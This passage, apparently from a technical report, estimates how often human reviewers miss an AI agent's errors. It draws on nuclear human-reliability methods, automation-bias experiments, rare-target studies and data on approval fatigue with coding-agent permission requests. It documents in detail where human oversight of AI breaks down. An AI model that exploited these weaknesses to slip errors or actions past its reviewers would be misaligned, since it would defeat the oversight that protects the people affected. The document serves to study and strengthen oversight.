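For an engineer on the loop, time can run out. The earlier calculation, in which the engineer had 60 seconds and needed 40 on average, used an ordinary bell curve and found a 9 percent chance of being late. The NRC guide recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required, because most crews finish at about the same time but a few take far longer. Kim and colleagues give the formula

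probability of being late = 1 − Φ[ln(time available / time required) / 0.3403],

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve and 0.3403 is the spread that Korean researchers found among reactor crews in a simulator. If 40 seconds is the median time, the result is about 12 percent. Network engineers may vary more than reactor crews, who train together for emergencies. With twice the spread, the chance of being late would be about 28 percent.

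IDHEAS-ECA distinguishes between kinds of mental work that older methods group together as diagnosis, and its guide explains how the NRC staff chose the numbers. But the method is laborious and requires the analyst to make many choices.

For a reviewer on a quiet shift, the four methods give miss rates of 0.1 to 0.2 (THERP), 0.14 (HEART), 0.2 (SPAR-H) and 0.16 (IDHEAS-ECA). The similarity of these figures makes the methods look more reliable than they are, because all four calculations start from the same interpretation of the reviewer's situation, and a small change in that interpretation can change any of the results substantially.

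### Sixty-seven data points

The UK's nuclear regulator faced a related problem when companies proposed reactors with computerised control rooms, because their safety cases estimated operator error with methods that predated the computers. *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a study for the regulator by the engineering consultancy Frazer Nash, collected published error rates for computer-based tasks. It found 67 data points, 53 of them from nuclear power. Some came from reactor simulators and others from experiments on everyday computing, such as clicking icons and searching menus.

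The researchers grouped the data by theme, with some data points belonging to more than one theme. They then calculated a geometric mean for each group by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and converting the result back into a probability.

| Theme | Geometric mean | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Complexity, including diagnosis | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.9 |
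| Moving between screens | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Following procedures | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| Reading data | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Operating controls | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| Team performance and communication | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| All data | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.4 |

People make more errors when they have to work something out than when they only have to read or click. The hospital reviewer's job is closest to the complexity group, whose 95th percentile is 300 times its 5th.

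Frazer Nash concludes that nobody can justify a central estimate for a computer-based task without data on the particular system and its context. It therefore rejects treating the geometric mean of 0.07 as the reviewer's miss rate and the percentiles as its margin of error. In its view, the pooled figures can at best inform uncertainty and sensitivity analyses, which test how far a conclusion depends on an assumed value.

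One reason is that the percentiles describe a collection of different tasks. If an easy diagnosis has an error rate of 0.003 and a hard one has a rate of 0.9, it does not follow that a third has a rate near 0.07. To place the hospital reviewer within the range, an analyst would need to know how hard each original task was and how good its display was, which the published papers consistently leave out.

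The data also lack very low error rates, whether or not these occur in practice, because an experiment with 500 trials cannot measure a rate of 1 in 10,000. High rates may be underrepresented too, because the nuclear organisations that supplied most of the data had already worked hard to design errors out. An ordinary company's software may therefore do worse. The researchers tried three ways of calculating confidence intervals for the mean, and all three failed, giving limits above 1 or intervals that did not contain the mean.

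The geometric mean is the wrong figure for a safety case with a target for the mean failure rate, even as a summary of the pooled data. If the 67 rates follow a lognormal distribution with roughly the percentiles in the table, their ordinary mean is about 0.07, more than three times the geometric mean of 0.02, mostly because of the few very high rates.

A wide range can still be useful. In the earlier example, with 10 bad proposals and 8 harmful overrides, the range for complex tasks implies that the reviewer would miss between 0.03 and 9 of the bad proposals. The hospital would have between about 8 and 17 failures, compared with 10 without a reviewer. The reviewer helps only if the miss rate is below 0.2. In a safety case that used 0.07, review would appear to reduce risk, but the range extends well above 0.2, so the data don't establish whether it does. If harmful overrides caused only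 2 failures, the reviewer would help at any miss rate below 0.8. That covers almost the whole range, so the hospital could decide to keep the reviewer without a better estimate.

### Records from simulators

Nuclear regulators and research institutes have tried to replace old tables with larger collections of data. Xing and colleagues searched the literature and sorted the results into 27 tables. The first 20 each cover one performance-shaping factor. The rest cover topics such as the lowest recorded error rates, the combined effect of several factors, the time people need, and how often they recover from a mistake. The sources include plant operations, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments, but also expert judgements of error probabilities, so not every figure is a measurement.

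The NRC staff based the numbers in IDHEAS-ECA on data available by July 2019. They relied most on operating data that nuclear plants had collected for human reliability analysis (HRA), and least on laboratory experiments on students. When they had only a few data points, or data that mixed several conditions, they estimated a range and used its middle. When research showed that a condition harms performance but supplied no error rates, they used a placeholder weight of 1.1 or 1.2.

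These placeholders matter for the hospital because every weight in the guide's staffing table is 1.1. The calculation raised each of the reviewer's error probabilities by 10 percent for the lack of a second person, but nobody measured that 10 percent. The base values also come from people who checked their own work or had colleagues check it. A lone reviewer may do considerably worse, and IDHEAS-ECA gives little help in estimating how much worse.

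Training simulators can supply better data because they produce rare emergencies on demand. In the NRC's SACADA programme (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application), reactor crews train on simulated faults, and the programme records their performance against each training objective as satisfactory, unsatisfactory or a deviation. Analysts treat the share of unsatisfactory results as an error rate. Unlike a one-off experiment, the programme adds data continuously. But crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, unlike the hospital reviewer, who expects the next proposal to be fine because 99 in 100 are.

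South Korea's HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction) database holds observations of crews in a full-scale simulator of the APR1400, a Korean reactor with a digital control room. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute used it to build EMBRACE, a method for estimating human error described by Kim and colleagues. EMBRACE divides emergency procedures into 22 types of primitive task, each with an error probability from the database. The probability is 0.00011 for reading a simple value, 0.00216 for diagnosing, and 0.00184 for operating a simple on-off control. The analyst adds up the probabilities for the tasks on the path the crew should follow, applies weights for poor conditions, and multiplies by the probability that the crew fails to correct the error. The chance of running out of time is a separate term.

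If the hospital reviewer reads one value, makes one diagnosis and clicks one button, the EMBRACE values add up to about 0.004, some 40 times lower than the IDHEAS-ECA estimate. Even the weight of 10 for inattentiveness would raise it only to 0.04. The estimates differ mainly because the reactor crews were following written procedures with the right instruments in front of them, while the reviewer has neither a procedure nor the operating schedule. EMBRACE is designed for procedure-following, so an analyst who used its low figure for the reviewer would be ignoring the difficulty of the job.

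A reader could not detect this mistake from the error factor. EMBRACE uses an error factor of 7 for probabilities between 0.001 and 0.006, which gives a range of roughly 0.0006 to 0.03 around 0.004. The IDHEAS-ECA estimate of 0.16 is far outside that range. An error factor covers uncertainty about the numbers in a method's tables, but not the possibility that the analyst chose a method built for a different kind of task.

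The values also show how little evidence there still is for particular tasks. Six ways of gathering information have the same error probability, 0.00011, and all three kinds of interpretation share a probability of 0.00216. Even a large simulator programme may record too few errors to distinguish between similar tasks.

### When analysts disagree

Regulators once judged HRA methods mainly by how they worked in theory. In an earlier evaluation, the NRC, with support from Sandia National Laboratories, compared methods with a list of good practices it had published in 2005 and described each method's strengths, limitations and data sources. Such a comparison can show that a method leaves out an important step, but not that its predictions are accurate.

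In the International HRA Empirical Study, teams of analysts used different methods to predict how likely reactor crews were to fail in simulated accidents and what would cause them trouble. The simulations, run at the Halden laboratory in Norway, included a loss of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. Assessors compared the predictions with what the crews did. But when two teams using different methods disagreed, the cause could be either the methods or the teams. A later study with crews from an American plant therefore had more than one team apply the same method to the same events.

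The NRC guide's main lesson from such benchmark studies is that analysts differ before they calculate anything. They picture the task differently, notice different obstacles and choose different ratings, and this is an important source of disagreement whichever method they use. The agency cites weak guidance on this early stage as one of its main reasons for developing the IDHEAS methods.

Analysts who all apply the method correctly can reach error probabilities for the hospital reviewer that differ by a factor of about 34, even if they disagree only about how to rate the missing operating schedule. The calculation above rated it as "moderately incomplete" information, which has a base value of 0.05 and gives an error probability of 0.16. A second analyst might argue that the information is merely "not readily available", because the engineer can telephone the operating theatre. That rating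 has a base value of 0.005 and gives an error probability of 0.018. A third might argue that a key indication is missing, because the schedule is the one fact that matters on the night of an operation. That rating has a base value of 0.2 and gives an error probability of 0.62.

The analysts could resolve some of this disagreement by watching the reviewer at work, since they would learn whether engineers telephone the theatre and how often anyone answers. They would still disagree to some extent, however. Frazer Nash cites research showing that assessors are unreliable at rating performance-shaping factors and at calibrating their estimates to real error rates, and sees reason to expect the problem to be worse for computer-based tasks.

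Software can reduce clerical differences between analysts. Kim and colleagues explain that analysts using EMBRACE by hand have to break down several procedures and work through long calculations, and can make errors. The EMBRACE software links each sentence of a procedure to the matching primitive tasks. Five specialists and a set of AI agents evaluated how easy the program is to use. Their evaluation does not establish that two analysts using the program would reach the same answer, or that the answer would match how crews behave.

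A safety case can show disagreement between analysts by having two of them work separately and publishing both results before they confer. The NRC guide recommends a similar check for a single analyst, who should add each important omitted factor to the calculation and see whether the decision changes. It also suggests splitting an event in two when the staff differ markedly, with one probability for an experienced crew and another for a less experienced one. The hospital could do this for its day and night staff.

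### Expert judgement in disguise

Critics of HRA can make a strong case from practitioners' own documents. THERP's tables rely heavily on the judgement of its two authors, and most SPAR-H multipliers come from THERP. IDHEAS-ECA fills gaps with interpolation, engineering judgement and placeholders. The analyst then uses more judgement to choose the ratings, and sets the recovery factor without any reference values. The three digits in a result such as 0.157 are more precise than the evidence can support. Xing and colleagues concede that many conventional methods lacked a strong data basis, and that the resulting uncertainties have sometimes been large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions.

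Practitioners reply that judgement is unavoidable and that HRA at least makes it visible. A safety case that simply counts the reviewer as a safeguard also relies on a judgement about human error, usually that the miss rate is close to zero, but gives critics nothing to check. In the IDHEAS-ECA calculation, a critic can find the base value of 0.05, see that the result depends mainly on it and argue for another. Analysts can also use evidence to correct a judgement expressed as a number. The NRC staff want to treat their present values as starting estimates with wide uncertainty and update them with Bayesian methods as data arrive, as the agency already does for equipment reliability.

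They also point out that an analysis can be useful even when its final number is poor. The three analysts whose estimates differed by a factor of 34 would all have identified the missing schedule as the main danger, and the hospital can put the schedule on the screen without knowing which of them was right. Frazer Nash starts out more sceptical but reaches a similar position. It argues that because the numbers are weak, a company should have to show that it has looked thoroughly for possible errors and designed them out.

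The reply is convincing about design but much less so about the comparison with autonomy. The hospital can improve a screen by knowing only which problem is worst, but to decide whether to keep the reviewer, it has to know whether the miss rate is above or below a threshold, which was 0.2 in the example with 8 harmful overrides. Estimates of 0.018, 0.16 and 0.62 fall on both sides of that threshold. Updating the estimates won't help much while the data come from reactor crews, because observing more people following emergency procedures won't show how often a network engineer approves a bad restart.

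The hospital can collect its own data with modest effort. Suppose it plants 50 bad proposals among the real ones over several weeks, blocks them from running, and finds that its engineers approve 8. The estimated miss rate is 16 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 7 to 29 percent if the misses are independent. The interval still includes 20 percent, but it is far narrower than the 0.3 to 90 percent range from the published data on complex tasks. The HRA is still useful for designing the test. It identified the missing schedule as the most likely cause of a miss, so the planted proposals should include restarts that are dangerous only because of an operation scheduled that night. If all 50 contained obvious typing errors, the test would show how well the engineers detect errors but almost nothing about how well they understand the proposals.

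## Adjusting human error for the task of supervising an AI

Most human reliability data come from people who did a job themselves. A reactor operator reads gauges, follows a procedure and turns switches, and the operator's error rate covers all of those actions. A person who supervises an AI reviews its proposals instead. The hospital's agent is right on 990 of 1,000 proposals, and an engineer who approved everything unread would make no mistake on those 990. Review can prevent failures only on the other ten, so the key number for a supervisor is the miss rate, the share of those ten that the supervisor approves.

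A supervisor's miss rate, the share of an AI's errors that the supervisor fails to catch, can be far higher than the same person's ordinary error rate, partly because the cases an AI gets wrong may also be hard for people. Suppose an AI agent submits 1,000 proposals to an engineer, of which 100 are hard because they concern badly documented servers and 900 are simple. Working alone, the engineer misjudges 30 percent of the hard proposals and 2 percent of the simple ones, for a total of 48 mistakes and an error rate of about 5 percent. The agent makes ten errors, eight of them on hard proposals. The engineer would misjudge 2.4 of those ten on average, so the miss rate is 24 percent even before accounting for the agent's influence on the engineer's judgment.

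The AI's answer can also change what the person thinks. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern about ten past intensive care patients, with and without an AI warning tool. Their ratings were 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. Nurses who saw misleading predictions consistently misjudged even some cases that nurses found easy on their own, where a human check would seem most useful. An engineer's record on unaided work may therefore understate the miss rate, even if it covers exactly the kind of proposal that the agent gets wrong.

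### Automation bias

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) defines an error of commission as following wrong automated advice despite evidence against it, and an error of omission as failing to act because the system raised no alarm. The hospital reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a dangerous restart even though the operating schedule is open in another window.

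Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch. If the agent fails to propose an urgent repair, the engineer has nothing to reject and may take the empty queue as a sign that the network is healthy. Unless the engineer monitors the network independently, the miss rate for such failures is close to 1. A second reviewer may not help much. Stein cites experiments in which teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag.

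People's predictions of their own behavior are poor evidence of what they will do. In flight simulator research that Stein describes, pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert shut it down when the alert came. An assessor who asks the hospital's engineers whether they would approve a bad restart may learn little about their miss rate.

The most direct estimate of a miss rate comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), in which 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They were told that the AI had reached 96 percent accuracy in validation, but its accuracy was 90 percent in the first block of ten recordings, then 60, 50 and 0 percent in the next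 three. The participants' own accuracy fell from about 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last.

There were only two possible answers, so every mistake in the last block agreed with the AI, which means the physicians accepted about 42 percent of its wrong outputs. They would have made some of these mistakes without the AI, but its influence led to others. Physicians who first judged the recordings unaided were more accurate before they saw the AI's answers than after.

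A popular remedy for automation bias is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the AI's. Half the physicians had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and could then revise their classification. In the last block, this group missed 48 percent of the AI's wrong outputs, compared with 35 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the procedure does harm, but a safety case cannot claim that the procedure lowers the miss rate.

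Only six of the 48 physicians reported noticing the decline without a prompt, and 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. As the AI got worse, physicians in the group that judged first lost confidence in their initial judgements, although these remained just as accurate. The experiment was partly artificial because the AI's reliability fell quickly and always in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong picture, so they could not separate the effects of the two faults. Every case in that block would have failed under autonomous control, but the physicians still rescued 58 percent of them.

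Radiologists let through more errors in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers, from 81 to 25 percent among moderately experienced ones, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. If any wrong rating counts as a miss, the miss rates were about 80, 75 and 55 percent.

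Explaining an AI's reasoning may not help people catch its errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey et al., 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 US states, who judged written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73 percent. An ordinary AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heat map showed which parts of the X-ray the model had used. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with the heat map, and the difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance.

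One biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in patients who did not have it. The results are changes in accuracy over whole sets of cases, so they do not give a miss rate, but they do show that biased predictions lowered accuracy more than unbiased ones raised it. Based on the changes measured without heat maps, AI advice would lower average accuracy if the biased model supplied more than about one prediction in five.

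*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the closest evidence on language models, from a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. That group's reasoning scores were 14 points lower after statistical adjustment, and its first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1 percent of the time, versus 90.5 percent for the other group.

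If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the physicians got about 38 percent of the altered ones wrong, or 46 percent using the trial's adjusted difference. Those figures are close to the heart-sound result. They include the about 30 percent of physicians who, according to NEJM Clinician, did not consult ChatGPT.

Some published rates look much lower because their denominator is all cases, including the many on which the advice was right. Stein reports that clinicians in several studies changed a right answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6 to 11 percent of cases. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, 33 of 800 readings by junior physicians, or 4.1 percent, were right without AI and wrong with it. If an AI is wrong in 10 percent of cases and leads people to abandon a right answer in 6 percent of cases, they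 have followed it on 60 percent of its errors. An assessor who entered 0.06 as the miss rate would understate it by a factor of ten.

### When errors are rare

Throughout the heart-sound experiment, at least one output in ten was wrong, while the hospital's agent is wrong only once in a hundred. Psychologists who study visual search have found that people looking for targets among other items miss a larger share of them when targets are rare.

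*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) showed this with specialists in a working clinic. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, gradually enough that cancer still appeared in only about 1 percent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists had more reason to try hard in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

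A reviewer who responds sensibly to the odds can miss more of the errors when errors are rare. Suppose the agent describes the affected server vaguely in 20 percent of bad proposals and 1 percent of good ones. If half of all proposals were bad, 95 percent of the vague ones would be bad, and an engineer would be right to reject them. If one proposal in a hundred is bad, only 17 percent of the vague ones are bad. An engineer who learns this from experience will start letting vague proposals through, including the bad ones.

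Many experiments support this explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The paper cites experiments in which rarity alone raised miss rates from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average effect.

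The effect was also larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. The hospital reviewer gets similar feedback, because the network keeps working normally after almost every approval.

Particular kinds of error can be much rarer than errors as a whole. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about inspecting luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The hospital reviewer might catch most mistyped server names and still miss most restarts that are dangerous only because of tonight's operation. If these restarts do the most harm, they need a separate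 miss rate.

The rarity of errors also reduces the benefit of a more reliable AI. If the agent's error rate fell tenfold, from 10 to 1 percent, and the reviewer's miss rate doubled from 15 to 30 percent as a result, the rate of unnoticed errors would fall only fivefold, from 1.5 to 0.3 percent.

When the hospital tests its reviewers, it has to account for how rare bad proposals are. Planting 50 bad proposals among 1,500 real ones over five weeks would raise the share of bad proposals from 1 percent to about 4 percent, which might make the reviewers more vigilant. Spreading the same 50 over nine months, as in the mammography study, would raise the share only to about 1.4 percent.

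Planted errors can also work as a safety measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10 percent of displays. They found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and revealed its position after each response. Many countries require a similar system at airports, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

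In a later experiment with two different targets, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Planting mistyped server names would therefore do little to help the hospital's engineers notice a dangerous restart. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in an earlier study, bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms. At the hospital, more false alarms would mean engineers overriding more good proposals. Becker and colleagues, however, found no increase in false alarms.

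### Attention and permission requests

People also miss rare targets because their minds drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the participant had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for the larger part of the rare-target effect, which conflicts with the view that people miss rare targets mainly because they change how much evidence they demand. If Dewis and colleagues are right, shorter shifts might help the hospital more than reminders that bad proposals exist. However, their participants searched for letters on home computers with nothing at stake.

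Software agents now put large numbers of people in the hospital reviewer's position. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission requests.

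The approval rate does not determine the miss rate. If 1 percent of requests are dangerous, users who approve 97 percent could be catching all of the dangerous ones or none. Measuring the miss rate requires commands known to be dangerous, and Hyrax, a software website, reports such a test. Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a miss rate of 86 percent. The miss rate rose from about 83 percent early in a session to about 95 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier missed 11 percent of the same commands. Anthropic, which benefits commercially if its agent can work with fewer interruptions, states that automatic review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

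The same users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, according to Hyrax. They may examine a plan more carefully because it comes up once and gives them something to judge, while permission requests are constant and mostly concern routine commands. The hospital could ask its engineers to review one maintenance plan per shift instead of dozens of commands. This would work only if the agent kept to the plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that experienced developers already treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draws on other researchers' evidence.

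Users can also change how they oversee an AI without anyone revising the safety case. New users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder. By 750 sessions, that share exceeded 40 percent, and interruptions had risen from about 5 to 9 percent of turns, Blockchain News reported. These users had moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the AI and interrupting it (on the loop). The figures do not show whether they interrupted the right actions. If a hospital gives its engineers the same option, its safety case cannot assume that a person approves every command before it runs.

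### Regaining understanding and losing skill

An engineer who has been watching passively has to work out what the agent has done before judging whether to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a loss of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and why. In the earlier calculation, an engineer on the loop with 60 seconds to stop a bad action had a 12 percent chance of being late. If the engineer needs another 15 seconds to catch up, the same formula gives 40 percent. The 15 seconds is an assumption, and the hospital should replace it with times from drills in which engineers are busy with other work when the fault occurs.

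More time does not guarantee a correct response. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected after ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the crew did not carry out the manual recovery the aircraft needed. Stein uses the crash to show how fragile skills and expectations can become when automation normally does the work, but cautions against blaming the crash on automation bias alone.

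Operators of an automated system lose their skills over months or years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operators have for the moments when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job with an AI agent may never acquire the skills needed to oversee it. A hospital, for example, could first notice this when it replaces engineers who used to maintain the network by hand.

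Little is known about how quickly miss rates rise as skills fade. If an engineer who now catches 70 percent of bad proposals lost 6 percent of that ability, as the doctors did in the tumour-detection study cited earlier, the miss rate would rise from 30 to about 34 percent. This increase is small compared with the effect of rare errors, but nothing suggests that the decline in skill would stop there. Schlicker and colleagues point out that having physicians judge first might help preserve their skills, even though it did not improve their accuracy in the experiment. The hospital might therefore have a reason to require independent judgements even if a short test showed no benefit.

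### Differences between reviewers

The heart-sound experiment suggests that people become less predictable when the AI fails. The standard deviation of the physicians' accuracy rose from 11.5 percentage points in the first block to 25.3 in the last. Each physician judged only ten recordings per block, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points in the first block and 16 in the last. The first block therefore shows no sign of real differences between physicians. In the last block, their individual miss rates still have a standard deviation of about 21 points after allowing for chance. The mean miss rate was 42 percent, so one physician might miss a fifth of the AI's errors and another more than three-fifths.

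In the trial in Pakistan, scores also varied more among physicians who received flawed advice (standard deviation 30.5 points) than among those who received sound advice (19.7 points). A safety case based on reviewers' performance while the AI is working well could therefore miss large differences in how they would respond to its errors.

Experience explains only some of these differences. It reduced the miss rate in the mammogram experiment from about 80 to 55 percent, and Stein cites systematic reviews in which experts were generally less vulnerable than novices. But experience did not affect the heart-sound results, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in how rarity affected professionals and novices. Morey and colleagues conclude that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes. The hospital therefore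 cannot assign its senior engineers a lower miss rate without testing them.

### Overriding a correct AI

Experts can also disregard an AI that is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI correctly identified every case of severe narrowing of the heart's aortic valve. Cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6 percent of the severe cases, and their reporting remained similar with the AI's help, particularly among the most experienced. Where the cardiologist's report is final, this corresponds to a harmful override rate of roughly 0.2 for severe cases.

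The first heart-sound block allows a similar estimate. The AI was right on 90 percent of the recordings, but the physicians' final answers were right on only 81 percent. The physicians must have turned about 10 percent of the AI's right answers into wrong ones if they missed all of its errors, and about 21 percent if they caught them all. If they missed 42 percent of its errors, as in the last block, the figure is 16 percent.

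An AI label may encourage people to intervene. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) reports an experiment in which education experts reviewed identical recommended grades, labelled as the work of an AI or a person. The experts corrected harsh grades more when they believed an AI had assigned them. These corrections may be right or wrong, so the result does not provide an override rate.

These rates are too high for someone who can only approve or reject, because many wrong rejections only cause delay. Claude Code users reject 3 percent of permission requests, so their override rate would be about 3 percent even if every rejected request were harmless. If one in five of those rejections caused a failure, as in the hospital example, the harmful override rate would be about 0.6 percent. People who approve requests without checking them carefully miss many errors, but they also have few chances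 to do harm by interfering.

### Evidence that supervisors can do better

Supporters of human review can object that participants in many of these experiments had little practice with a failing AI and did not answer for the consequences, conditions that a good employer would avoid. Stein cites aviation research in which training reduced automation bias, particularly when trainees experienced deliberate failures of the automation rather than only hearing warnings about them. This difference may explain why a 20-hour course failed to protect the physicians in Pakistan, although nobody has compared the two kinds of training on the same task.

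Personal responsibility can also help. In experiments that Stein describes, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission, but having to comply with a procedure did not reduce errors in the same way. The hospital could make one engineer responsible for each approval and discuss any misses with them. Adding a required signature might not have the same effect.

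Giving physicians information about the reliability of a language model's advice has improved their diagnostic reasoning scores. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement came partly from the other models' ratings, so a safety case that relies on it must also consider what happens when those models make the same mistake.

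People miss some targets because they respond too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer. The hospital could hold each approved command for ten seconds so that the supervisor can cancel it with a button. Forcing people to wait before they answer appears less useful, since Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which such a delay did not eliminate the rare-target effect.

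Critics of human review can reply that working conditions are often worse than those in experiments. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, time pressure and competing demands to make oversight harder in clinics. The favourable evidence shows that the miss rate can fall, but not how low it can go in a busy job where the AI is wrong one time in a hundred.

### Ranges for the miss and harmful override rates

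Few validated error rates exist for operators advised by language models. The two physician trials used written cases with planted errors, and Stein acknowledges that direct operational evidence from nuclear safety review is limited. An assessor without local data has to use a range of error rates from the most similar task and state how much of it is assumption.

Multiplying the effects can produce impossible results, as it did with SPAR-H's multipliers. Rarity raised the mammography miss rate by a factor of 2.5, which would turn the heart-sound miss rate of 42 percent into 105 percent. Multiplying the odds, the probability of a miss divided by the probability of a catch, keeps the result below 100 percent. In the mammography study, rarity multiplied these odds by about 3.1, which would raise a 42 percent miss rate to about 70 percent. This assumes that rarity affects people the same way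 whether or not they see AI advice, which nobody has tested.

The hospital reviewer's 70 percent miss rate is several times the 10 to 20 percent that the human reliability methods gave. With 8 harmful overrides per 1,000 proposals, the reviewer would make outcomes worse, because the miss rate is far above the 20 percent threshold. With only 2, the threshold rises to 80 percent and the reviewer would improve outcomes. The ranges in the table below are starting points for such calculations, and the hospital should replace them with its own test results. In the table, *m* is the miss rate and *w* is the harmful override rate.

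| Rate | Condition | Suggested range | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* | Errors common, no AI advice shown | 0.1–0.2 | Measured at 0.12 by Evans and colleagues; wider range assumed |
| *m* | Errors in about 1 case in 100, no AI advice shown | 0.3–0.4 | Measured in visual search; assumed for other tasks |
| *m* | Professional sees wrong AI advice and the evidence | 0.35–0.5 | Measured by Schlicker and colleagues; calculated from the trial in Pakistan |
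| *m* | Fine distinctions, after a run of correct advice | 0.55–0.8 | Measured with simulated AI advice on mammograms |
| *m* | AI advice shown and errors in about 1 case in 100 | 0.5–0.8 | Assumed, by combining separate studies |
| *m* | Kind of error that appears in fewer than 0.15 percent of cases | 0.7–0.9 | Measured at 0.73 in a game; rest of range assumed |
| *m* | Long series of permission requests | 0.8–0.95 | Measured in one test, reported by Hyrax |
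| *m* | AI fails to propose a necessary action and the reviewer sees only proposals | 0.9–1 | Assumed |
| *m* | Failure training, personal accountability and risk cues | 0.2–0.4 | Assumed; studies measured improvements but not this rate |
| *m*, late responses only | Human on the loop with 60 seconds to act | 0.1–0.4 | Calculated from assumed response times |
| *w* | Reviewer gives the final answer and every wrong override is a failure | 0.1–0.2 | Calculated from measured accuracy on heart sounds |
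| *w* | Reviewer can only approve or reject and most wrong rejections cause delay | 0.001–0.01 | Rejection rate measured; share that does harm assumed |
| *w* | Reviewer can edit commands | 0.01–0.05 | Assumed |

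## Estimating AI error and how well it is known

The examples so far assume that the hospital's agent is wrong in 10 of every 1,000 proposals. A real hospital would have to estimate this AI error probability, *a*, and state how far off the estimate might be. Otherwise it would be comparing a reviewer whose weaknesses are listed in detail with an agent whose error rate is the vendor's unverified figure.

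### How many tests a claim needs

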